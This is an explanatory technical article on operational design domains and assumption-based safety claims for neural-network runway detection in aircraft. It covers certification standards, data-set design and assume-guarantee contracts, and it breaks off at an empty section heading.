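# Operational design domains and assumption-based safety claims for machine-learning perception in aircraft

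## What is an operational design domain, and why does learned perception need one?

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the machine-learning part of a system is designed to work. For a camera on an aircraft, these include daylight, visibility and the distance to the object it must detect. The term has become important in aviation because manufacturers want neural networks to do jobs that pilots do by looking out of the window. Finding the runway on approach is one of the best documented of these jobs. A camera in the nose of a light aircraft photographs the ground ahead, a neural network marks the runway in each image, and conventional software uses the runway's outline to calculate where the aircraft is and how far it is from the correct descent path.

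*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind from the Swiss company Daedalean, which flew it in Florida in March 2021 with researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) present. The system gives the pilot much the same steering cues as a radio-based instrument landing system, but needs no equipment at the airport. The motive is that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, according to a figure the paper cites, and that jamming or an outage can cut off satellite guidance.

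Calling this function safe could mean that its mistakes are rare or that they do no harm, since nobody would claim that the network never misplaces a runway. A claim that mistakes are rare needs to specify whether it covers all runways in all weather or only approaches to Florida airports on a clear spring day. Whether mistakes do harm depends on who uses the output. A pilot who is watching the runway anyway can ignore a wrong line on a display, but an autopilot coupled to the same line will follow it.

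The same question comes up for other uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined, with Boeing, a taxiing system that detects the taxiway centreline and obstacles. Daedalean has a companion product that looks for other aircraft. Drones and air taxis that may have to land away from an airport need a way to tell whether people are on the landing site. Depending on the use, a dangerous mistake could be missing an aeroplane, missing a person, or mistaking a taxiway for a runway.

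### How engineers train the network

Programmers could write a runway detector by hand, with rules about edges, colours and shapes. The usual objection, which Airbus engineers give in Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, is that handwritten rules are too brittle when the surroundings vary freely. Balduzzi and colleagues also say that such rules fall far short of the accuracy a landing system needs.

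Supervised learning replaces the rules with examples. Engineers collect images of runways, and people mark the four corners of the runway in each one. The engineers then choose a type of network, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at arbitrary values. A loss function measures how far the network's predicted corners are from the marked ones, and an optimisation algorithm changes every parameter slightly to reduce that distance. The computer repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers train several candidates, compare them on a second collection, the validation set, and pick one. They then run it on a test set. In Daedalean's case, a separate group assembled the test set and kept it from the developers. The network does not change after that, and EASA's guidance covers only models that have stopped learning by the time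 of approval.

A little notation shows where the trouble lies. Training makes the average error over the collected examples small:

$$E_{in} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(\hat f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the network, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ the corners that a person marked in it, and $m$ the measure of error. What matters in service is the expected error over images that nobody has collected:

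$$E_{out} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[m\big(\hat f(x),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $f(x)$ gives the true corners and $\mathcal{X}$ stands for all the images the camera might deliver, together with how likely each one is. A network can memorise its examples, bring $E_{in}$ close to zero and still fail at the next airport. Engineers say that a network generalises when the two errors stay close together. But $E_{out}$ has no value at all until someone has fixed $\mathcal{X}$. Add approaches in haze to the set of possible images, and the same network, with not one parameter changed, has a different error.

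### Why nobody can trace the behaviour line by line

Programmers write conventional avionics software to meet written requirements. Reviewers can trace each line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, and testers check that their tests have run all the code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, makes this last check stricter for more critical software. At the most critical level, testers must show that each condition in every branching decision can independently change that decision's outcome.

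A neural network has no such lines to follow. It has millions of parameters, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect or understand them one at a time. Test coverage is also weaker evidence for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. For example, one photograph of a runway at noon would give full coverage even if the network fails in haze.

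A frozen neural network, properly implemented, gives the same answer to the same image every time, although people often describe the difficulty with such systems as randomness. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on AI in aviation, for example, set out in 2019 to deal with systems that have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", a phrase that Balduzzi and colleagues quote. The difficulty is that the network's outputs follow correlations in the training data and not requirements that a person wrote, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. An assessor who wants to know why the network behaves as it does must therefore look at the data and at how the developers validated the result, a point that also comes up in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

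### How bad a failure is, and how rare it must be

How much evidence regulators expect depends on what a failure would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on systems in large transport aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Each class except the mildest has a limit on its average probability per flight hour. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level (DAL) that industry standards normally assign to each class.

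| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
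| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The bottom figure means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so the chance that a given catastrophic condition ever occurs in that fleet is below one in ten. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and applicants must assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely. For the simplest light aircraft, the agency has accepted a much looser figure of around one in a million per flight hour.

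Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. Software instead fails because of mistakes in the requirements, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same situation recurs. Aviation therefore uses development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct such mistakes. The DAL sets how much of this work the developer must do. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

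Learned functions fit neither the hardware nor the software pattern of failure well. Their errors look statistical, like those of a worn part, because the network misplaces the runway in some fraction of images. But the errors originate in development, as software faults do, and they cluster. If low sun causes errors, they will recur on approach after approach into low sun, and an average over thousands of midday approaches will not show them.

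For this reason EASA has added the concept of learning assurance. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation, defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The learned part must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be robust. The wording closely follows the definition of development assurance, but developers now look for the errors in the data and the training.

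Regulators have been cautious about how far this can extend. In Issue 02, EASA said that it would at first accept no learned components containing items at level A or B. That limit could exclude even a system that only displays information to the pilot. EASA acknowledges that the Daedalean system, used this way, could contribute to hazardous failure conditions, which normally call for level B, and that linking it to the autopilot could make those conditions more severe. The FAA began at a lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its pathfinder project, a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it.

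A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. People who certify civil aircraft more often talk of showing compliance with a rule, but their reasoning is much the same. They identify the possible failures, assess how bad each would be, and give evidence that each is rare enough. For the runway function, the hard part of the definition is "a given environment", because a network's error rate applies only to a particular range of images, and the argument cannot use the rate without describing that range.

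### Where the idea of a domain comes from

Aviation has long tied claims to stated conditions. The standard example is the flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must operate properly. Landing minima set similar limits for weather. On an ordinary (Category I) instrument approach, the crew may not go below the decision height, which is at least 200 feet, unless they can see the runway or its lights, and the visual range along the runway must normally be at least 550 metres. The FAA also expects equipment to work throughout the aeroplane's normal operating envelope, and in the turbulence, lightning and precipitation that can reasonably be expected.

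Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) note in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that the term came from the car industry. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it to distinguish Level 4 vehicles from Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself only within its operational design domain, such as certain roads in certain weather, while a Level 5 vehicle can drive itself wherever a person could. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that the automotive guidance can transfer directly to aircraft, because aviation regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance, and any new method must fit existing engineering standards.

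EASA adapted the J3016 definition of an operational design domain (ODD) to mean the conditions under which a particular ML constituent is designed to work properly, such as weather, geography or time of day. An ML constituent is one or more trained models packaged with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. EASA's definition also covers the range and distribution of each parameter and any dependence between parameters.

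EASA also defines an operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole AI-based system is designed to work. According to EASA, aircraft designers already record operating conditions at system level, but not as formally as a learned system needs, so the OD formalizes that practice. The ODD then refines the OD, because a system-level description is too coarse for choosing training images. In the runway example, the OD has parameters such as altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds the brightness and contrast of the image, which matter much more to a network than to a pilot planning a flight.

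Kaakai and colleagues define the ODD slightly differently, as the part of the OD that designers allocate to a given layer of the system, though they allow it to be larger than the OD, to leave some margin, or smaller, where the learned part cannot feasibly cover the full range. Regulation is also still developing. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had not published its responses to the public comments as of September 2026.

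### Why the domain does more work for a learned function

For a conventional instrument, the operating conditions mainly mark the limits of use. If a radio altimeter works at 1,000 feet and at 2,000, its designers can explain from the physics of radio waves why it will work at 1,500. Nobody has a comparable equation for predicting whether a learned perception model that recognizes a runway in sunshine will recognize it in drizzle. Developers have to rely on the sample of images to link tested conditions to untested ones, so they need to define the operational design domain before they train the model.

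The ODD determines which data the developers collect. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that any method offering guarantees on unseen data needs "explicit and strong assumptions about the input data space". In the notation above, the ODD is the engineers' written description of $\mathcal{X}$. Daedalean's operating limits include all seasons, so the developers need winter images. However, the limits exclude runways whose centreline and designation markings are covered by snow, so the developers do not need images of those runways and may not make claims about them. The limits also require a visibility of at least 4 km and a sun more than 5° above the horizon. If there is little data near one of these limits, the measured error applies to a narrower set of conditions than the claim. This is why EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a precondition for data sets of adequate quality.

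The domain also determines what the aircraft has to check in flight. EASA intends the ODD to guide data monitoring in operation as well as data collection beforehand. Daedalean's design stops guidance when the aircraft leaves the operating limits, and a separate subsystem tests whether each incoming image is of the kind for which the performance results hold. Some conditions are easy to check. The aircraft can calculate its distance to the runway from its position, and the height of the sun from its position and the time. It is harder to check whether the markings are clear enough, because the best evidence on board is the same image that the network is using.

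## How are the operating conditions written down, from the aircraft to the neural network?

Engineers derive a runway detector's domain from the conditions in which the whole aircraft has to work, through a process called allocation. Designers divide the aircraft's functions among systems, divide each system into subsystems, and continue down to single items of hardware or software. Each part receives its share of the requirements and operating conditions. Kaakai and colleagues extend this practice to machine learning. Designers allocate some of a subsystem's conditions to the ML constituent, and these form the constituent's domain. They then allocate some or all of those conditions to each trained model inside it, and these form the model's domain.

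At every level, the description lists the parameters, the permitted range of each and, where it matters, how often each value occurs. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind, rain or dust, and for a camera they include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's state, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle. System health parameters specify whether the function has to work only when everything else on board works, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

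### A worked example from take-off

Kaakai and colleagues start their example from a flight envelope in altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). A learned function assists only during take-off, so its constituent has to cover just the low, slow part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Because the designers have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, they give the model a smaller domain that begins at 0 feet. The constituent still has to handle a take-off at −500 feet, so its designers must send that input to an alternative, such as conventional software, instead of the model.

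Heavy aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed the Mach 0.4 limit during take-off. The designers may have meant to exclude freighters, in which case the limit is right and the product's users need to know about it. Or they may have missed a requirement, which they will discover when a cargo airline starts using the product. The product would then operate at up to Mach 0.5, but the evidence from development covers only the specified domain, which stops at Mach 0.4.

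A model's domain can also be wider than the operating conditions it was derived from. This leaves a margin, and training on the wider range can make the model more accurate and stable within those conditions.

Kaakai and colleagues use the same example to illustrate their categories of data that such a function can encounter. The examples in the table refer to the model's domain, which is Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet.

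| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, in a combination the function must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, since no runway is that high |
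| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but outside what the designers intended, because an unlisted parameter matters | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Here, "edge case" describes where a point lies relative to the limits, although engineers often use the term for anything rare. A corner case can be common, since every take-off from a runway at sea level begins at a corner of the model's domain, at Mach 0 and 0 feet. A point's category also depends on whether it is judged against the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent, and Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent. Designers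 can use these categories to divide responsibilities between the two. The model must behave correctly at its own edges and feasible corners, and the constituent must handle points inside its domain but outside the model's.

Inliers and novelties are hard to detect because their values look normal. A wrongly scaled altitude of 2,000 feet passes every range check, though a second, independent altitude source could expose it. In the warm-air case, the speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as it would to an ordinary take-off at Mach 0.225. (The numbers are illustrative, since no weather would lower the Mach number by a quarter.) Checks on altitude and Mach number cannot reveal the error, because the designers never listed temperature.

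### A domain for finding the runway

The take-off example needs only two numbers. A camera function needs more, and companies seldom publish the details. The best public example comes from LARD, a set of runway images made by Airbus, the French aerospace research centre ONERA and partners. Most of the images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen position. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters and adds four other conditions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same list to show how a domain and its data set can develop together.

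Neither group explains how an aircraft would measure all these conditions in flight. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) reuse the list in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and suggest satellite positioning for the aircraft's position and inertial sensors for its angles. The last column of the table gives the obvious candidates for the remaining rows.

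| Parameter | Range | Unit | Means of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the centreline to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 | nautical miles | Satellite position and stored runway coordinates |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8 to −2.2 | degrees | Satellite position and stored runway coordinates |
| Lateral path angle | −4 to 4 | degrees | Satellite position and stored runway coordinates |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | −10 to 10 | degrees | Inertial sensors and stored runway heading |
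| Pitch | −8 to 0 | degrees | Inertial sensors |
| Roll | −10 to 10 | degrees | Inertial sensors |
| Threshold stripes (the "piano") on the runway | Present | yes or no | Airport database |
| Runways whose approach cone contains the aircraft | 1 | count | Satellite position and airport database |
| Runway fully visible in the image | Yes | yes or no | The image itself |
| Light | Clear daylight | no number given | Clock and position, for the sun's height |
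| Weather | No clouds, rain or other adverse weather | no number given | Weather reports, or the image itself |

The aiming point is where a landing aircraft aims, 300 metres past the threshold (the start of the landing runway). The two path angles, measured from that point, describe how far the aircraft is above and to the side of the runway. The list contains no system health parameters, so it neither allows nor excludes a dirty lens or a misaligned camera.

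Cappi and colleagues reached this list in stages. They began with the cone alone. An object detector draws a box around each runway in the image but cannot by itself tell which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use, so they restricted the domain to situations with one candidate. They then chose Google Earth Studio to make the images. Because it could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, they added clear daylight to the conditions under which an aircraft may use the function.

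Cappi and colleagues consider such restrictions normal, provided that someone reports each new one back to the people responsible for the whole system. The procedure is sensible, but it means that a restriction may reflect only what the developers could obtain. Cappi and colleagues also say that a later version of their generator can use Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removes the reason for this restriction.

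The ranges in the table are also wider than the domain, because the whole runway must be visible. At 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the aiming point, the aircraft has already crossed the threshold and the runway's near corners are behind the camera, so that part of the distance range is excluded.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) revised the list in *LARD 2.0*. The landing approach now runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the conflict. The lateral limit shrinks to 3° either side, and the vertical range widens to between −5.2° and −1.8°. The permitted roll now depends on distance: 30° beyond 4,500 metres, 15° from there to 2,500 metres, and 10° closer in. They also cover airports with several runways, because airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. They kept the clear-weather condition because some of their five image sources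 can still show only clear weather and they wanted to compare all five.

### How sharp are the limits?

Images near the written limits are hard to classify as inside or outside them. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in different image sources, so an aircraft position just inside the cone in one source may be just outside it in another. The angles also interact, because rolling an aircraft and then pitching it changes its yaw relative to the runway. They therefore added an "extended" band for cases in which some parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit.

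They used the band to test whether training a model beyond its domain helps. They trained one detector only on runways inside the domain and another on runways in both the domain and the band. The test images contained 8,178 runways in the band. The first detector found 4,632 of them (57%), although its training targets had included no such runways, and the second found 7,808 (95%).

On runways strictly inside the domain, the second detector scored lower, 0.63 against 0.70 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Part of this gap is an artefact of the measure, which counts every correct detection in the band as a false alarm. The result supports giving the model a wider domain than the system needs, at least for geometry, where engineers can easily generate images just past a limit.

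Even a carefully defined data set can contain images outside its domain. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 of the original LARD training images against the cone and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. Ducoffe and colleagues had generated the approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each range. This noise is unbounded, which may explain some of the images outside the cone. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training, but this does not ensure that the remaining ones cover the whole domain.

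### From the aircraft's position to the image

A neural network receives pixels, and the conditions in the cone are distances and angles. Developers need to know what each limit means for the image, both to choose training data and to recognise an image that does not belong. For geometry the translation is exact. LARD's software uses two standard matrices. One moves a runway corner $P$ into coordinates centred on the camera, using the camera's position $C$ and a rotation $R$ computed from pitch, roll and yaw:

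$$(X, Y, Z) = R\,(P - C)$$

Here $X$ points right, $Y$ down and $Z$ forward. The other matrix projects the corner onto the image, at column $u$ and row $v$:

$$u = c_x + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = c_y + f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

The point $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. LARD 2.0 uses images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a 60° field of view, so $f$ is about 887.

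With that camera, the limits of the original cone become limits on the image. At the maximum distance of 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, the threshold is about 5,260 metres away and a runway 45 metres wide covers about 8 pixels, which sets the minimum size. Sideways, the aircraft may be up to 4° off the centreline and point up to another 10° away, so the aiming point can appear up to 14°, or 221 pixels, left or right of the image centre. Vertically, the aiming point is between 2.2° and 3.8° below the horizontal and the camera points between 0° and 8° below it, so the aiming point appears at most 90 pixels above the centre and 59 below.

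With the wings level, these limits confine the aiming point to about 6% of the image. Roll rotates this area about the centre by up to 10°. The wider angles in LARD 2.0 enlarge this area to roughly a third of the image, so a model for the newer domain has to detect runways across much more of the image.

In Ducoffe and colleagues' data, the runway centres cluster around the middle of the images. Almost none are near the top or bottom, partly because the pitch range rules out those positions and partly because the team expected users to crop a watermark from those parts. A developer can also run the calculation backwards. If a detector reports a runway in the top corner of an image, either the aircraft has left the cone or the detector is wrong.

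### Deriving the list step by step

Cappi and colleagues developed their procedure for one function. EASA asks every developer to trace the domain's parameters back to the OD, but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

Developers start with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what, and how work is divided between person and machine. It includes scenarios in which the system is outside its design conditions. The developers then write the OD as a table in which each row includes or excludes a condition, such as "altitude, 10,000 to 66,000 feet". Any condition missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers have to validate that assumption. Next, they break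 the system into functions to see which ones a learned model will perform.

Developers write the constituent's domain only after this, using the same kind of table with two more columns, one for how the values are distributed and one for the sensor that supplies them. They convert each condition into the form in which the constituent receives it, add the sensors' characteristics, ask experts which features of the scene matter, and search existing standards and data sets for anything they have missed.

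Werner and colleagues tried the method on PyCASX, a research system that warns pilots of a coming collision and advises them how to avoid it. It has no camera, and its neural networks compress tables of advice that would otherwise take up too much memory on board. One constituent gives vertical advice and another horizontal advice, each with its own domain.

The conversion step changed the altitude condition because the vertical constituent needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, the difference that matters is at most 10,000 feet, so the table gives a range of −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

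The horizontal constituent's domain has 16 entries. Werner and colleagues compare it with an earlier six-entry domain for the same task from a research consortium called MLEAP. The earlier domain omits the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could enter the training set. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects what the best advice is.

Werner and colleagues judged that their method fully met 72% of the EASA requirements they had selected and partly met the others. One important gap is the distribution of each parameter, which EASA expects a domain to include. The table's distribution column is blank except where a parameter has a single fixed value, because the researchers had not yet collected data. Some of the fixed values are also hard to believe, such as a pilot reaction time of 0 seconds, which follows earlier research, and no error in satellite positions. The table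 doesn't let developers make one limit depend on another, so it could not include the LARD 2.0 rule that ties roll to distance.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Another DLR team, with several of the same members, works in the opposite direction. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can often name the parameters but cannot say how they depend on one another. They therefore derive those dependencies from recorded flights.

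Each recorded state, for instance a particular combination of relative altitude, climb rates and time to collision, becomes an anchor point. Around anchor $i$ they place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new state $x$, they combine the functions of all $N$ anchors into one score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

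The score is close to 1 if at least one anchor is very near or many are fairly near. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the team sets using held-out recorded states. If the team also has examples of states that must stay outside the domain, the software shrinks the nearest bells until those examples score close to 0.

The team first tried this on artificial shapes with known answers, such as a ring and a banana. It then applied the method to the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance functions, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchor points respectively, and compared the results with the known domains on a million test states. At every threshold, over 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the known domain. But the recorded flights did not cover much of the permitted range, and with the threshold set to reject about 10% of states like the recorded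 ones, the method accepted only 59% of the test states inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

A simpler way to enclose recorded data is to stretch a convex surface around the outermost points. For the vertical function, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the data and tested whether each method would wrongly include it. The convex surface included 55% of the test points in the removed region, while their method included 4%, or about 0.5% after they gave it examples from that region marked as forbidden.

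The method therefore errs on the cautious side, but Christensen and colleagues point out that it shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The resulting domain would include a dangerous situation that pilots often fly through and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. EASA also wants the domain to determine which data a developer must collect, but a domain built from the collected data cannot show that any are missing. Werner and colleagues say it is unclear whether EASA would accept such a domain. A more modest use, which Christensen and colleagues also recommend, is to support an expert's list. If the expert included a region where there are no data, that region should be reviewed.

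### Conditions that resist numbers

All the methods described so far work best on quantities that an instrument can measure. Cappi and colleagues ask that each parameter have a recognised name that people understand, and either a numerical range or a fixed set of values. Aircraft position easily meets these criteria. People understand the terms "haze" and "worn markings", but neither has an agreed boundary.

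The most common way to specify haze is by visibility, the distance at which people or instruments can make out objects, as in Daedalean's minimum of 4 km. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026), a paper on routing aircraft around bad weather, grades the hazard with thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 statute miles, or 3, 1 and 0.5 miles for air taxis and similar craft. It advises operators to establish their own values through flight tests and manufacturers' guidance. Visibility is convenient because airports already report it. But a network relies on the contrast in an image, and haze of the same visibility can look very different depending on whether the sun is behind the haze or behind the aircraft.

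Cappi and colleagues instead suggest translating weather into properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast, and giving each a range and distribution. They want developers to justify the translation, and note that the distributions may differ between airports. Toulouse and Montreal, for example, have different weather.

LARD's images have no record of weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. They then flagged images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. These properties are easy to compute on board, but they don't identify the operating condition. Low contrast, for example, may come from haze, a dirty lens, or grey concrete in a grey landscape. Dario and colleagues therefore treat the method as a check for unfamiliar images,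 not as a check on the operational design domain.

Other researchers name the weather conditions but don't give numbers for them. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) introduces a set of simulated approaches to Atlanta in rain, fog and snow. The researchers found the simulator's weather too uniform, so they used an image generator with text prompts to vary the droplets, fog density and mixture of cloud. This produces useful variety for training, but the prompts can't serve as operating limits because nobody can check whether the fog outside an aircraft matches a phrase in a prompt.

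For markings, Cappi and colleagues sort the features of a scene into four groups, based on what people look for. Primary features are those a person needs to see to call the object a runway, such as its four-sided outline, clear border and main markings. Secondary features, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be absent. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference. The last group contains signs that the object is something else, such as cars or a central barrier, which suggest a motorway.

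This lets experts describe conditions that they cannot measure and check whether the network has learned to rely on the wrong features, such as the colour of the fields. It does not set limits on those conditions. Even the primary features depend on distance, because the markings are too small to see from several kilometres away, where a runway and a stretch of motorway can look much the same.

LARD's condition on markings requires threshold stripes but sets no limit on how faded they may be. When Bougacha and colleagues cleaned the images for LARD 2.0, they discarded those with heavily degraded or missing markings. Many of these were faults in the satellite pictures, but an image of a runway with badly faded paint would look much the same and would probably have been discarded too. Runways with faded stripes are therefore inside the domain as written but largely absent from the data. A developer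 can close the gap by collecting images of such runways or by excluding them in writing. If the developer excludes them, somebody has to know the condition of the paint before each approach.

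## How does a safety claim depend on stated assumptions?

A developer who excludes runways with faded threshold stripes can claim that the network finds the runway whenever the stripes are legible. That claim is an implication:

$$A \Rightarrow G$$

$A$ stands for the assumptions, such as legible stripes, daylight and visibility of at least 4 km. $G$ is the guarantee, for instance that every corner the network marks is within 3 pixels of its true position.

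An implication is false only when $A$ is true and $G$ is false. The developer's claim therefore stays true on an approach to a runway with no legible stripes, whatever the network does, but it gives no assurance about that approach. Adding assumptions also makes an implication easier to prove. If a developer assumed that the network had marked the corners correctly, the claim would be certain but would give no assurance about the network's output.

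Showing that the aircraft is safe on the approach requires a further argument that either $A$ holds all the way down, or the aircraft detects that $A$ has failed and switches to a fallback, such as a go-around. A scoped claim is a safety claim that states its conditions and what replaces it when they fail.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write out the connection between desk work and flight more fully:

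$$(m, x \models \hat G)\ \wedge\ (w, e, m, x \models A)\ \Rightarrow\ (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". On the left, $m$ is the engineers' model of the system and $x$ is the material they worked with, such as training and test images. On the right, $w$ is the real aircraft and $e$ is its surroundings. For the runway detector, $\hat G$ might be an error rate measured on the test set, and $G$ the corresponding error rate in service. The assumption $A$ justifies inferring $G$ from $\hat G$. For example, Li and colleagues suggest assuming that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model.

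Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each by topic. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the engineers' models and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee in these papers, but perception assumptions were rarer for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Some papers include perception implicitly in a larger model of the system, but then a reader cannot tell which visual conditions the guarantee depends on.

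### Contracts between components

The runway function is a chain of components, each relying on the one before it. Engineers describe such chains with assume-guarantee contracts. *Pacti* (2023) defines a contract as a pair $(A, G)$ of assumptions and guarantees. An environment is valid if it satisfies $A$, and a component implements the contract if it satisfies $G$ whenever it operates in a valid environment. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), engineers can join two components if the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next.

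In the runway function, the camera's contract might assume a clean lens and guarantee a sharp image. The network's contract assumes a sharp image from inside the domain and guarantees corners within 3 pixels. The positioning software's contract assumes corners of that accuracy and a camera that points in the recorded direction. It guarantees a position accurate to a few metres, which the autopilot's contract assumes. When engineers combine these contracts, the assumptions that no component guarantees become the assumptions of the whole function. Here they are the clean lens, the camera's direction, the daylight and the paint on the runway.

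A broken assumption can cause harm even when the network works correctly. Suppose a hard landing knocks the camera half a degree out of alignment. With the LARD 2.0 camera, this shifts the whole image by about 8 pixels. The network still correctly marks the runway corners where they appear in the image, but the positioning software places the runway half a degree to one side, which is about 26 metres at a distance of 3 km.

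Engineers can also derive a missing component's contract from the contracts for the whole system and the existing components. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains this operation, called the quotient. Similar reasoning can produce a perception function's assumptions from the aircraft's safety requirement.

An all-or-nothing contract of this kind suits a network badly, because a network that misplaces the runway in one image in 10,000 breaks a guarantee to locate the runway's corners correctly every time. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate contract for each operating situation, with a probabilistic assessment of how well the evidence supports the guarantee in that situation. The assessments for a perception component can then serve as evidence for the assumptions of the components that use its output, so engineers don't have to build one fragile statistical model of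 the whole system.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work with contracts for a simulated car that must keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. A perception contract gives, for each state of the car, a range within which the network's output should lie. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the network's real outputs stay within the range in every environment in a stated set.
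- Correctness: the car stays safe as long as the outputs stay within the range.

Engineers can check correctness by analysing the car and its controller. They have no such analysis for a perception network operating in fog, so they check conformance against data.

Miao and colleagues turned the idea into a correction that works while the car is driving. The software uses the network's output to estimate which states the car could be in, then acts on the riskiest. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe. The researchers suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the estimated ranges did not contain the true state, so the conformance condition did not hold.

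### Claims, context and assumptions in a safety argument

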